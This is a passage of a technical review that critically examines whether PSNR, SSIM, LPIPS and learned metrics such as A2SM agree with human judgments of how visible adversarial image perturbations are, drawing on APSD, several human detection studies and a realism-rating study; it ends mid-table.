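The team concludes from these results that existing scores are inadequate for attacks and that people perceive adversarial perturbations very differently from ordinary distortions. The team's own PSNR figures suggest otherwise, since PSNR's rank correlation is higher on attacked images (0.885) than on any of the four ordinary datasets they tested, where it ranges from 0.255 on PIPAL to 0.873 on LIVE. SSIM does worse on APSD than on LIVE and CSIQ, but better than on TID2013 and PIPAL.

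PSNR does worse on APSD than in the 2019 study, where it reached 0.958. APSD mixes more kinds of change, and its attack strengths vary less. The largest FGSM budget is 16 times the smallest, a range of 24 dB, compared with 200 times and 46 dB in the 2019 study.

The results table in the accepted manuscript has no row for LPIPS, although the text beside it mentions a run with LPIPS's original weights. AHIQ, another learned metric, had a rank correlation of only 0.457 on APSD with weights trained on other data, about half of PSNR's. Retraining on APSD raised it to 0.972. LPIPS might not do as badly without retraining, but good results on ordinary distortions evidently don't guarantee good results on attacks.

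### What the difference maps reward

The rating scale may explain some of PSNR's lead. A difference map leaves out the photograph, including any texture that might hide a change.

Suppose every pixel in two greyscale pictures, one of a clear sky and one of dense foliage, is changed by 3 levels, up or down at random, and an observer notices nothing in either within five seconds. The two difference maps look alike, and both pictures should get about the same rating. PSNR is also the same for both, at 38.6 dB, but SSIM is roughly 0.87 for the sky and 0.997 for the foliage. Speckle is probably easier to see against the sky, so SSIM has the order right, yet this difference would reduce its agreement with the ratings.

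Researchers who study image compression also need to grade damage that people can barely see, and they amplify it much more cautiously. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used in JPEG AIC-3, a standard for such tests. The method doubles the difference from the original in each colour channel, enlarges the picture and alternates it with the original ten times a second. Observers say which of two compressed versions flickers more. The amplified change stays inside the picture, where texture can still mask it.

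AIC-3 also includes comparisons without amplification. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) treats the scale from these plain images as the one the method must ultimately estimate. APSD has no equivalent for changes that observers missed, so it provides no link between "appears at 10×" and how the actual photograph looks.

The multipliers also differ greatly. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) used a factor of 2 and found that larger factors push more pixel values to the end of the brightness range, which distorts the amplified change. APSD uses factors of 5 to 20. Very faint changes are less likely to reach that limit, but at 20× any grey difference above 12 levels becomes pure white.

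The maps can't explain everything, because for most images in APSD, most observers never reached that step. Most of the images with an average of 0.8 or more came from C&W and FGSM, the latter mainly at its weakest setting. Each setting has at most 400 images, so images with such averages must make up less than a quarter of the dataset. Some averages just below 0.8 also include map-based scores from observers who missed the change.

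Excluding images with invisible perturbations would remove most of this effect. Liu and colleagues charted the correlations for images with an average rating below 0.8 and concluded that existing scores perform poorly there too. They don't state in their written summary whether PSNR keeps its lead over SSIM, which is the comparison that matters for this objection. Some drop in the correlations would be normal in any case, because leaving out the best-rated images narrows the range of ratings.

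### A rule that would discard most ratings

Before averaging, the team removed outliers. For each image, they computed the mean of the 15 ratings and their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then

$$\delta = 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 0.51\,\sigma.$$

According to the paper, any rating more than $\delta$ from the mean is an outlier. But $\delta$ measures how uncertain the mean is, not how widely individual ratings vary. If ratings are normally distributed, only about 39% of them fall within $\delta$ of the mean, so the rule would discard about nine of every 15.

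In the team's chart of the intervals, $\delta$ is between about 4 and 9 points out of 100 for most images. Each grade of annoyance spans 20 points, so an observer could lose a vote over a disagreement of less than half a grade.

The rule does the most damage when some observers see a change and others don't. Suppose twelve people miss a change and rate the image 90, while three see it and rate the image 60. The mean is 84 and $\delta$ is 6.3, so the rule keeps the twelve ratings and drops the three. The average rises to 90, as if nobody had noticed the change. In the earlier example, with eight ratings of 90 and seven of 75, the mean is 83 and $\delta$ is 3.9. Every rating is then an outlier, so the image has no average.

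Liu and colleagues cite an International Telecommunication Union standard for judging television pictures, ITU (2002), which lists the confidence interval and the screening of observers as separate procedures. The current edition, ITU (2023), uses the 1.96 formula only to report the uncertainty of a mean. Its basic screening method counts how often each observer's scores fall at least two standard deviations from the mean, or about 4.5 if the scores are not normally distributed. If this happens in more than 5% of cases and the deviations go in both directions, the method removes all of that observer's scores rather than individual ratings.

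It is unclear whether the team applied the rule as printed. Evenly split ratings like those above probably occurred among the 10,586 images, and the paper doesn't explain how it would average an image with no ratings left, so a mistake in the description is plausible. The team offers the complete dataset for download, and anyone with the individual ratings could recompute the averages and see which version they match. Until someone does, the least trustworthy ratings in APSD are those of images where only a few people noticed the attack, which are also the images for which a stealth score would be most useful.

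### A metric trained on the ratings

Liu and colleagues used APSD to train their own metric, the Attention-based Adversarial Stealthiness Assessment Model (A2SM). It runs the original and the attacked image through two existing networks. One, ResNet-50, picks up local detail, and the other, a vision transformer, relates distant parts of the picture to each other. A2SM takes the difference between the two images' features and gives more weight to places where the change is strong or where the original has important content. For each patch $p$ of the picture, it then predicts a score $S_p$ and an importance $A_p$, and combines them as

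$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_p A_p S_p}{\sum_p A_p}.$$

The team trained A2SM on 60% of the photographs and tested it on another 20%, where it reached a rank correlation of 0.978 and a linear correlation of 0.984. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, as above, it would misorder about 6% of pairs, compared with 15% for PSNR. It also ranks the FGSM and GUAP pair correctly, with scores of 0.32 and 0.55.

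Little of that improvement comes from the new design. Six other learned metrics scored between 0.942 and 0.972 after retraining on APSD, with AHIQ the highest. A2SM without its two weighting modules scored 0.970. The full A2SM scored only 0.875 on attacked images when trained on TID2013, slightly below PSNR, which needs no training. Training it on LIVE, CSIQ or PIPAL gave scores between 0.767 and 0.825.

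The gain therefore comes almost entirely from training on APSD's own images and ratings. This supports the team's case for a dedicated dataset, but it also means A2SM has learned any quirks of the rating scale, including any bias towards pixel error from the difference maps.

A2SM was tested on new photographs, but with the same twelve attacks at the same 36 settings used in training. It could therefore do well partly by recognising an attack's pattern and predicting the usual rating for it. A harder test would leave one attack out of the training data and then evaluate A2SM on it. The team compared perturbations aimed at four classifiers and judged that the choice of attack affects the pattern much more than the choice of classifier. This is reassuring about new target models, but it makes the lack of a test on new attacks more important. A2SM trained on APSD also transfers poorly to other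 kinds of image damage, with rank correlations of 0.728 on TID2013 and 0.531 on PIPAL.

### Raising A2SM's score with a second attack

A2SM is a neural network, and a small perturbation can fool it. Liu and colleagues took FGSM images from APSD and added a second FGSM step that changed each pixel value by at most 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels. This step used the gradient of A2SM's output to push its score toward a perfect 1.

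| Budget of the first attack | Average rise in A2SM's score | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| 0.01 | 0.183 | 0.297 |
| 0.02 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 0.04 | 0.165 | 0.251 |
| 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.154 |

The score rose for every image. In the middle three rows, the average rise is close to 0.2, the width of one grade. An image that A2SM had scored at 0.32, like the FGSM example above, would typically move from "annoying" to "slightly annoying". PSNR is much harder to shift this way. For an image whose values have all changed by 0.04, an extra change of 0.005 can change PSNR by at most about 1.2 dB, and can raise it only by undoing part of the first attack.

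The team did not have people rate the images again after the second step. They argue that such a small change hardly affects the look of an image that is already visibly damaged, which is reasonable for the larger budgets. At a budget of 0.005, however, the second step could double the change to some pixels, so the damage may have become easier to see even as the images' scores went up.

Because of this weakness, Liu and colleagues recommend using A2SM only to judge finished attacks, and using pixel norms or other traditional scores to guide an attack while it runs. At least some attack researchers still rely on other measures. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, from October 2026, reports nine measures of stealth, including PSNR, MS-SSIM and LPIPS but not A2SM, to avoid relying on a single perceptual model.

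## Attacks with the same pixel budget but different detection rates

Few attack papers collect ratings on the scale of APSD. More often, researchers show people a mix of altered and clean images and measure how often they notice the alterations. These detection tests are usually small, but some compare several attacks at the same pixel budget, and a few also report similarity scores.

### Detection rates and false alarms

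A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that people call altered. Someone who calls every image altered detects 100% of the attacks. Someone who does so only when certain may detect few of them, even if many looked suspicious. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. If people call clean and altered images altered equally often, $d'$ is zero, however high the detection rate. The formula assumes that people's impressions of clean and altered images follow two bell curves of equal width.

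*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could detect its attack, M-Attack-V2. Ten groups of participants labelled 50 images as perturbed or clean without seeing the originals. Half the images were clean, so chance accuracy was 50%. At a budget of 16 brightness levels, participants detected 42% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they detected 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%.

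The paper's 42% detection rate at a budget of 16 considerably understates how visible the attack was, because participants rarely called any image perturbed. The paper concludes that the other 58% of the images pass the human check. Participants' sensitivity ($d'$) was about 1.85 at a budget of 16 and 0.88 at a budget of 8. People with the same sensitivity but no preference for either answer would detect about 82% of the attacked images at 16 and 67% at 8.

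Another way to deal with response bias is to balance the trials. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who completed about 138,000 trials. Each trial showed two images for a tenth of a second each, with a grey gap between them, and asked whether they were completely identical. Each perturbed image and its original were used in four trials: perturbed then original, original then perturbed, perturbed twice, and original twice. Because half of these pairs were identical, guessing or always giving the same answer would be correct 50% of the time.

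Participants got 51% right at an L2 of 1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), so they could barely see the change, if at all, in such a short time. They got 97.4% right on easy trials with two different photographs, so inattention doesn't explain the result. But an L2 of 1 is a very faint change, with a PSNR of 51.8 dB at 224 × 224 pixels, the size implied by the paper's conversion between norms. The perturbations targeted neurons in a monkey's visual cortex instead of a classifier. The paper reports detection accuracy for only one perturbation strength and gives no SSIM or LPIPS scores, so it doesn't test whether any score ranks images correctly.

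### What people notice at 4, 8 and 16 levels

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how well people detected attacks at four strengths. They recruited 330 people through the site Prolific and first showed them labelled examples of a clean, a faintly altered and a strongly altered image. Each person then saw 50 bird pictures, one at a time. These were ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four attacked with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. None of the 50 was labelled as the original, but participants could compare versions from memory.

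Participants almost always missed the changes at a budget of 1, but they detected a majority of the attacked images at 4 and over 80% at 8. A bias toward calling pictures altered can't alone explain these results. Four in five pictures were altered, but people who called every picture altered would also have caught the faintest attacks. Redgrave and Czajka argue that attacks at 8 may be "too easily noticed to be considered truly successful adversarial attacks". Their results are consistent with the threshold of 4 levels that Sen and colleagues measured for FGSM on the panda. Redgrave and Czajka don't report PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, so their study does not validate those scores.

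Results were similar for faces when people could see the original. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw an original and a perturbed portrait side by side, with 30 pairs at each pixel budget. They could answer that the first image was perturbed, that the second was, or that both were the same. They were right 35% of the time at a budget of 4, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16.

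The paper treats 35% as chance because there were three possible answers. But a person who sees no difference would normally answer "same" instead of guessing, and "same" was wrong for every pair. If most participants did this, they noticed about a third of the changes at a budget of 4. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers were "same", so readers can't check whether they did.

The same paper lists a PSNR of 59.95 dB and an SSIM of 0.986 for one version of its attack at a budget of 4 levels. That PSNR corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about a quarter of a level, which seems too small for an attack allowed 4 levels. The paper lists no scores for the protected images at budgets of 8 and 16, so it can't show whether the scores change with the detection rates.

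The pixel budget predicts detection poorly across studies. With a budget of 8 levels, participants detected 27.4% of the perturbed images in Zhao's study and over 80% in Redgrave and Czajka's, although neither group saw a labelled original beside the image. The attacks, photographs and participants' willingness to answer "altered" all differed, so the gap has no single clear cause.

### Four attacks with a budget of 16

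Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks in one test. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, all with a pixel budget of 16. The participants believed that exactly half of the images were perturbed and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed, without seeing the originals.

In fact, all 40 images were perturbed, so the average share picked had to be 50%, whether participants saw every perturbation or none. Random picking would give 50% for every attack. A share of 30% means only that an attack's images usually looked less altered than the others, not that 70% of them escaped notice.

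| Attack | Share picked | PSNR implied by average L2 (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 24.9 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 24.4 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 27.1 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 28.9 |

The paper reports only L1 and L2 distances, apparently averaged per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, so the PSNR values here are converted from L2. The distances come from the paper's main set of 100 images, not the ten images per attack used in the test. PSNR correctly separates the two M-Attack versions from the other two attacks. But AnyAttack has a slightly higher PSNR than SSA-CWA, even though participants picked AnyAttack's images far more often. The paper reports no SSIM or LPIPS values, so the test does not validate either metric.

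*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) reports PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS alongside a human detection test. Eight people viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. The test used 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks, including the paper's own, LTA.

| Images | Called modified | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 88.5% | 26.9 | 0.765 | 0.232 |
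| LTA | 81.0% | 22.3 | 0.742 | 0.235 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 25.9 | 0.718 | 0.323 |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 23.3 | 0.757 | 0.124 |
| Clean | 8.5% | | | |

The paper gives chance as 50%, but four in five images were modified, so a person who always answered "modified" would be right 80% of the time. The false-alarm rate was low, so this strategy does not explain the detection rates. Together, the detection and false-alarm rates give a $d'$ of about 2.6 for P2FA and 1.2 for DiffAttack, so even the least visible attack was clearly detectable.

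P2FA has the best PSNR and SSIM of the four attacks, although people detected it most often. DiffAttack has the best LPIPS and was detected least often, but P2FA has the best LPIPS of the other three, so LPIPS doesn't fully match people's answers either. The scores in the table are averages for attacks made with one classifier, ResNet-50, and the paper doesn't state which classifier was used for the test images. But P2FA has the highest PSNR and SSIM, and DiffAttack the lowest LPIPS, with all three classifiers in the paper.

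Not all of these attacks stayed within the same budget. A strict limit of 16 levels guarantees a PSNR of at least 24.0 dB, but LTA and DiffAttack average less than that. LTA penalises changes above 16 levels but doesn't forbid them. The test used only four attacks and eight people, so it can't establish a general ranking of the scores, and Shaar and colleagues describe it as only a directional signal. It does show that an attack with a higher PSNR and SSIM can still have a higher detection rate.

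### Black-box attacks on face recognition

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested the largest set of attack settings, 24 combinations of attack and strength, in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. They used four attacks that work without access to the face-recognition model's internals.

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues first showed Mechanical Turk workers a clean face and a strongly attacked one as examples. Each worker then labeled ten faces, some altered and some not, as "altered", "not altered" or "can't tell", without the originals beside them. Eleven workers judged each face, and it counted as correct if the majority label was right. Each attack setting had 100 faces and 110 workers. The researchers give chance as 50%.

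| Attack | Accuracy, ε = 12 | L2 | DSSIM | Accuracy, ε = 20 | L2 | DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 47% | 4.7 | 0.015 | 60% | 5.9 | 0.025 |
| Bandits | 42% | 5.0 | 0.016 | 54% | 6.7 | 0.033 |
| SimBA | 56% | 3.5 | 0.010 | 59% | 4.8 | 0.016 |
| Square | 71% | 8.5 | 0.033 | 97% | 15.0 | 0.059 |

DSSIM is a distance based on SSIM, usually (1 − SSIM)/2, so lower values mean more similar images. The budget ε here limits the total size of the change to an image, not the change to each pixel. Square is much easier to detect than the other attacks at the same budget, largely because it makes bigger changes. It uses the full budget, while the others stop as soon as they fool the model.

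Square at ε = 12 and Bandits at ε = 20 have the same DSSIM (0.033), but accuracy was 71% for Square and 54% for Bandits. L2 ranks the two attacks correctly.

L2 and DSSIM both separate obvious attacks from faint ones, but they rank the faint ones poorly. Over all 24 settings, the paper's figures give a rank correlation with accuracy of about 0.77 for L2 and 0.76 for DSSIM. Among the 17 settings with an average L2 below 7, both fall to about 0.45. The team concluded that neither measure captures what people notice because neither has a linear relationship with accuracy, but a measure can rank attacks correctly without one. The two measures also rise and fall together, so the team is right that listing DSSIM beside L2 adds little.

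Some of the disagreement is noise. With 100 faces per setting, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For Square, accuracy even fell from 71% to 60% when ε rose from 12 to 14. Majority voting also makes the figures hard to compare with other studies. If each worker is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time.

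### Why the pattern matters at equal amplitude

Detection rates vary partly because people see some patterns of change more easily than others. Visibility depends heavily on how coarse the pattern is, which vision scientists measure as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. People see faint stripes best at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree, and much less well when the stripes are finer.

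In the 2019 laboratory study, one degree covered about 37 pixels. At that density, stripes one pixel wide have 18.5 cycles per degree, and stripes eight pixels wide have 2.3. If both patterns move every value up or down by 8 levels, they have the same PSNR, but the wide stripes are much easier to see. Moving closer to the screen lowers the frequency of both and makes the fine stripes easier to see. The Square attack alters coarse square regions, which may therefore make it easier to see on faces than its larger L2 alone would.

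People can notice strong changes even at low frequencies. Shaar and colleagues found that LTA concentrates its changes at lower frequencies than the other attacks, but people detected it about as often as GI-FGSM. LTA's root-mean-square change was also larger, at about 20 levels against 13, so the test can't separate the effects of frequency and amplitude.

Texture masks a change best when the two have a similar scale and orientation. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues noticed that attacks seemed easier to spot on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, possibly because skin has little texture to hide noise.

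SSIM allows for masking only roughly, because it measures how much brightness varies in a window but not at what scale. Suppose a sharp edge divides a window into two flat halves, one at level 50 and the other at level 150. Adding random noise of ±8 levels lowers the contrast-structure term only to about 0.99, compared with 0.48 on a flat patch. SSIM treats the edge like texture that fills the window, although people may still see the noise in the flat halves.

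Scores also vary between images with the same budget. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average SSIM of 0.63 (standard deviation 0.12) and an average LPIPS of 0.24 (standard deviation 0.13) at a budget of 16. The paper explicitly states that it does not call its perturbations imperceptible on the basis of these scores, because it has no human test.

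Colour also affects detection, because people see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness. With the colour weights from APSD's difference maps, raising a pixel's red, green and blue values by 8 levels each raises its brightness by 8. If each value moves up or down by 8 at random, brightness typically changes by only 5.3 levels, and the rest of the change is in colour. Colour PSNR is the same in both cases, but the random change should be harder to see when it forms fine speckle. This supports the reasoning in *Anti-I2V*, which alters images in Lab, a colour space that separates lightness from colour. The same reasoning doesn't extend to large areas of changed colour, because people see coarse colour patterns well.

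## Realism ratings of recoloured and regenerated images

Unrestricted attacks don't limit how much pixels can change, so they can recolour a whole object or repaint the entire scene. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which proposed one such attack, states that these attacks can be imperceptible to people even though they usually change an image a great deal. *SCOOTER* collected ratings from 346 people on images from six of these attacks. The similarity scores agreed poorly with the ratings, and on five of the six attacks, none of the 15 scores reached a rank correlation of 0.3.

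### Judging one image at a time

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed one clear object and had no watermarks, filters or other visible editing. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks with a budget of 4 levels.

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv, from *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), shifts the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amount. cAdv recolours selected regions with a colourisation network. NCF, from *Natural Color Fool*, gives each part of the scene colours taken from a collection of real photographs.

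The other three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffAttack alters a diffusion model's internal representation of the photograph while trying to preserve the photograph's structure. People detected it least often in the test by Shaar and colleagues. AdvPP generates an image meant to keep the original's content, but tends to sharpen edges and deform background objects. ACA produces a picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

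Participants first took a colour-vision test and had to pick the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from a single attack, on a five-point scale from -2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"). They saw one image at a time, without the original beside it. In total, they gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and 17,300 to attacked images.

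The instructions told participants to count unnatural colours, filters and unusually sharp edges as modifications, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. People who come across an image without these instructions or incentives would probably be less suspicious.

### Failing by a wide margin

An attack counted as imperceptible only if the average rating of its images was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because a small study may miss a real difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes at the start that the gap exceeds 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data rule out a gap that large both above and below the rating of real photographs.

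The margin of 0.2 came from a simulation in which the team drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each colour attack. The average rating of real photographs could shift by almost 0.2 depending on who was in the group. The margin therefore reflects chance variation between groups, not how much suspicion an attacker can tolerate.

| Attack | Attacked images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
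| AdvPP | -0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemAdv | -1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | -1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | -1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | -1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | -1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed. They would also have failed under a somewhat looser margin, because even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the limit. The team later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which is designed to change each image as little as possible. It also failed, with a gap of 1.01, and fooled the classifier on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs.

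The choice of classifier may have made the attacks easier to spot, because fooling a classifier that resists small changes takes larger ones. Fazlija and colleagues note that NCF and cAdv changed colours more noticeably than in the sample images from those attacks' own papers. Image size may also have helped the raters. AdvPP produces images 256 pixels square and DiffAttack works at 224 pixels square, while the real photographs kept their original dimensions. If the website enlarged the smaller images, they would have looked blurrier.

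### Fifteen scores compared with the ratings

Since the first version of July 2025, the team has added an analysis of individual images. For each attacked image, they averaged the human ratings and computed 15 full-reference metrics, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. They calculated rank correlations separately for each attack, adjusting the signs so that a positive value always means agreement with the human ratings.

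| Attack | Images rated | Ratings per image | Best metric | Worst metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 422 | 8.8 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| cAdv | 893 | 3.4 | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, -0.087 |
| NCF | 1,839 | 1.7 | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| DiffAttack | 1,125 | 2.2 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 10.4 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | CW-SSIM, -0.156 |
| ACA | 1,099 | 2.3 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |

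(TOPIQ, PieAPP and WaDIQaM are learned metrics, like LPIPS. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and CW-SSIM is a version of SSIM designed to tolerate small shifts.)

The best and worst correlations limit what the other metrics' correlations can be. LPIPS was not the best metric on any attack, so its correlation was at most 0.459 on SemAdv, 0.267 on DiffAttack and 0.169 on the other four. The same limits apply to PSNR, which was best only on NCF, at 0.149. SSIM was worst on SemAdv, and its correlation can't have exceeded 0.267 on any attack.

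Faulty software is an unlikely explanation. The team computed the metrics with a public library, IQA-PyTorch, whose implementations match human ratings much better on ordinary distortions. On TID2013, IQA-PyTorch's *Performance Benchmark and Calibration* lists rank correlations of 0.627 for SSIM, 0.745 for LPIPS and 0.917 for TOPIQ.

Some of the correlations in the table are too small to distinguish from zero. With 241 images, the 95% confidence interval for TOPIQ on AdvPP runs from about -0.03 to 0.22. Even if none of the 15 metrics were related to the ratings, the best of them could easily reach 0.1 by chance. SSIM's correlation on SemAdv is also too small to distinguish from zero, but TOPIQ's correlation of 0.459 on the same attack is clearly above zero.

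The paper's broader claim, that objective metrics rank the attacks in almost the reverse order of human ratings, rests on different evidence. The paper combines eight measures into one ranking, which puts NCF, the attack people rated worst, in first place. Seven of the eight compare whole collections of images, not each image with its original. One of these, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger when a collection is small. NCF fooled the classifier on about 2,700 photographs and has a distance of 147, while AdvPP fooled it on 241 and has a distance of 1,865. Attacks with fewer images have larger distances, with cAdv the only exception among the six. NCF's good result may therefore be largely due to its high success rate, and it isn't evidence about PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

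### Too few ratings for some attacks

Having few ratings per image lowers any metric's correlation with human ratings. NCF has the most rated images but only 3,050 ratings in total. Since participants saw random images, more than half of the rated NCF images probably have just one rating.

The raters also judged NCF's images to be modified so consistently that they left little variation for a metric to predict. The average rating of -1.69 is only 0.31 above the bottom of the scale, and every answer other than "definitely modified" scores at least one point higher than the bottom. At least two thirds of the answers must therefore have been "definitely modified", and the same holds for cAdv. Many images from these attacks must have the same average rating of -2, so the ratings give no order among those images for a metric to match.

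Neither problem explains the result for AdvPP. Its images have about ten ratings each, more than those of the other five attacks, and their average rating is well above the bottom of the scale. Yet no metric reached 0.1, while TOPIQ reached 0.459 on SemAdv, which has slightly fewer ratings per image. One likely reason is that SemAdv applies a single colour shift to the whole picture, so its images differ mainly in how large and how unnatural that shift is, whereas AdvPP changes different things in different pictures.

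The study also ran each attack at only one setting and did not pool the attacks, so its results don't measure how well the metrics distinguish mild attacks from severe ones.

### Fidelity and realism

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure fidelity, or how closely an image matches a particular original. The participants judged realism, or whether an image looks like an unedited photograph. An attack that turns a green lizard a natural shade of brown lowers fidelity but may not change realism at all. Giving a person's face a slight green tint lowers fidelity less, but makes the picture look edited.

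Real photographs received an average realism rating of only 0.87, with a standard deviation of 1.30, higher than the 1.17 for attacked images. Full-reference metrics can't predict any of the variation among real photographs, because they compare each one with itself and give it the same perfect score.

Part of the variation comes from disagreement between raters, but some photographs probably look suspicious to most people, for example because indoor lighting has turned them yellow. An attacked version of such a photograph will look suspicious too, even if the attack changed very little. A full-reference metric measures only the differences between the original and the attacked image, so it does not capture this cause of low ratings.

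The team has released the images and ratings, so anyone could test how much this matters. Each original has about six ratings on average. The difference between the average ratings of an original and its attacked version would roughly measure how much realism the attack removed, and LPIPS or PSNR might predict that loss better than they predict the raw rating.

ACA shows the difference between fidelity and realism most clearly. It has the lowest average TOPIQ of the six attacks (0.278), as you would expect from a method that generates a nearly new image, but people rated its images third most realistic. AdvPP and NCF have almost the same average TOPIQ (0.359 and 0.346), but people rated AdvPP's images the most realistic and NCF's the least.

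Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the images one at a time without the originals. Its average ratings of the six attacks had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking, compared with 0.37 for TOPIQ. This is consistent with the idea that having the original helps little in predicting realism, but six attacks are too few to settle the matter. GPT-4o was still no substitute for human raters, as it rated only 29% of AdvPP's images as modified.

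### Small giveaways and missing colours

A small flaw can ruin an image's realism without much effect on its score. For example, DiffAttack often garbles written text. Suppose the text on a shop sign covers 1% of a picture, and the attack changes only that text, with a root-mean-square error of 60 levels. The mean squared error over the whole picture is 36, and PSNR is 32.6 dB. A faint change of 6 levels across the whole picture gives the same PSNR. Someone who reads the sign will immediately notice something wrong, but may accept the faint change as grain from an old camera. SSIM and LPIPS also average over the picture, so they can understate a local flaw in the same way.

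SSIM has a further problem with recolouring because IQA-PyTorch, by default, computes it from brightness alone (in *pyiqa.archs.ssim_arch*), whereas it computes PSNR from all three colour channels. The study doesn't state which version it used, but the default is the most likely.

SemAdv changes a pixel's colour but keeps the largest of its red, green and blue values the same, though that value can move to a different channel. It could turn a flat brick-red patch (200, 80, 60) into a blue one (60, 124, 200). With the usual weights for red, green and blue, both patches have a brightness of about 114, so SSIM computed from brightness would be almost exactly 1, while colour PSNR would be only 6.8 dB.

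SSIM ignores colour, but that can't fully explain its result of 0.071 on SemAdv. SSIM measures brightness, which most hue shifts also change to some extent. Fazlija and colleagues report moderate positive correlations on SemAdv for nearly all the metrics, including other versions of SSIM that use only brightness by default.

### Recolouring, regeneration and faint noise

For recoloured or regenerated images, a PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS score, good or bad, is therefore very weak evidence of whether a viewer without the original would take the image for a real photograph. The study does not show how well the scores predict whether people notice a difference when they can see both versions.

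The near-zero correlations also don't carry over directly to small additive noise, such as the speckle from FGSM or PGD, because none of the six attacks works by adding such noise within a small pixel budget. Recolouring can replace one natural appearance with another, but speckle rarely makes a clean photograph look more natural. As the noise gets stronger, the image usually becomes less faithful to the original and less realistic. Redgrave and Czajka's participants, who had no labelled original to compare with, detected far more of the attacked images at larger budgets. PSNR falls as the budget grows, so for a given attack and photograph, lower PSNR goes with greater suspicion.

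## Images altered to fool the similarity score itself

Most of the correlations so far come from images made by attacks that did not use the score being tested. An attack can also use the score itself, either as its target, like the second attack that raised A2SM's ratings, or as its limit, like the LPIPS-based attacks in Laidlaw's study. A high correlation on other images then does little to guarantee that the score will match human judgment. Even 10,000 rated images cover a tiny part of all possible images, and a search that follows the score's gradient can find the rare ones where the score differs from human judgment.

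A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a patch of 64 × 64 pixels already differs from its original, and we move each of its 12,288 colour values up or down by a small amount ε. If $g_i$ is the slope of the score $s$ with respect to the $i$-th value, the score changes by about

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. If an attacker gives each change the sign of its slope, nothing cancels and the sum is $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. If all the slopes are equally steep, the attacker's pattern moves the score $\sqrt{12{,}288}$, or about 111, times as far as random noise does, even though the two patterns are the same size and may look much alike. A score that handles random noise well can therefore still change sharply under a pattern computed against it.

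A perturbation designed to fool a similarity score can change the score a lot although people see no difference. It can also visibly damage the image while keeping the score good. The second failure is the bigger problem for papers that cite a good score as evidence that a perturbation is hard to see.

### Reversing a score with a faint change

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu took 12,227 examples from BAPPS in which all five raters agreed on which of two damaged patches was closer to the original. They then perturbed the patch that a similarity score ranked closer until the score ranked the other patch closer. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most 3.8 brightness levels out of 255, and the FGSM attack by at most 6.4. A third attack changed a single pixel.

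The three middle columns give the share of initially correct choices that each attack reversed:

| Score | Correct before | FGSM | PGD | One pixel | Correct before and after PGD |
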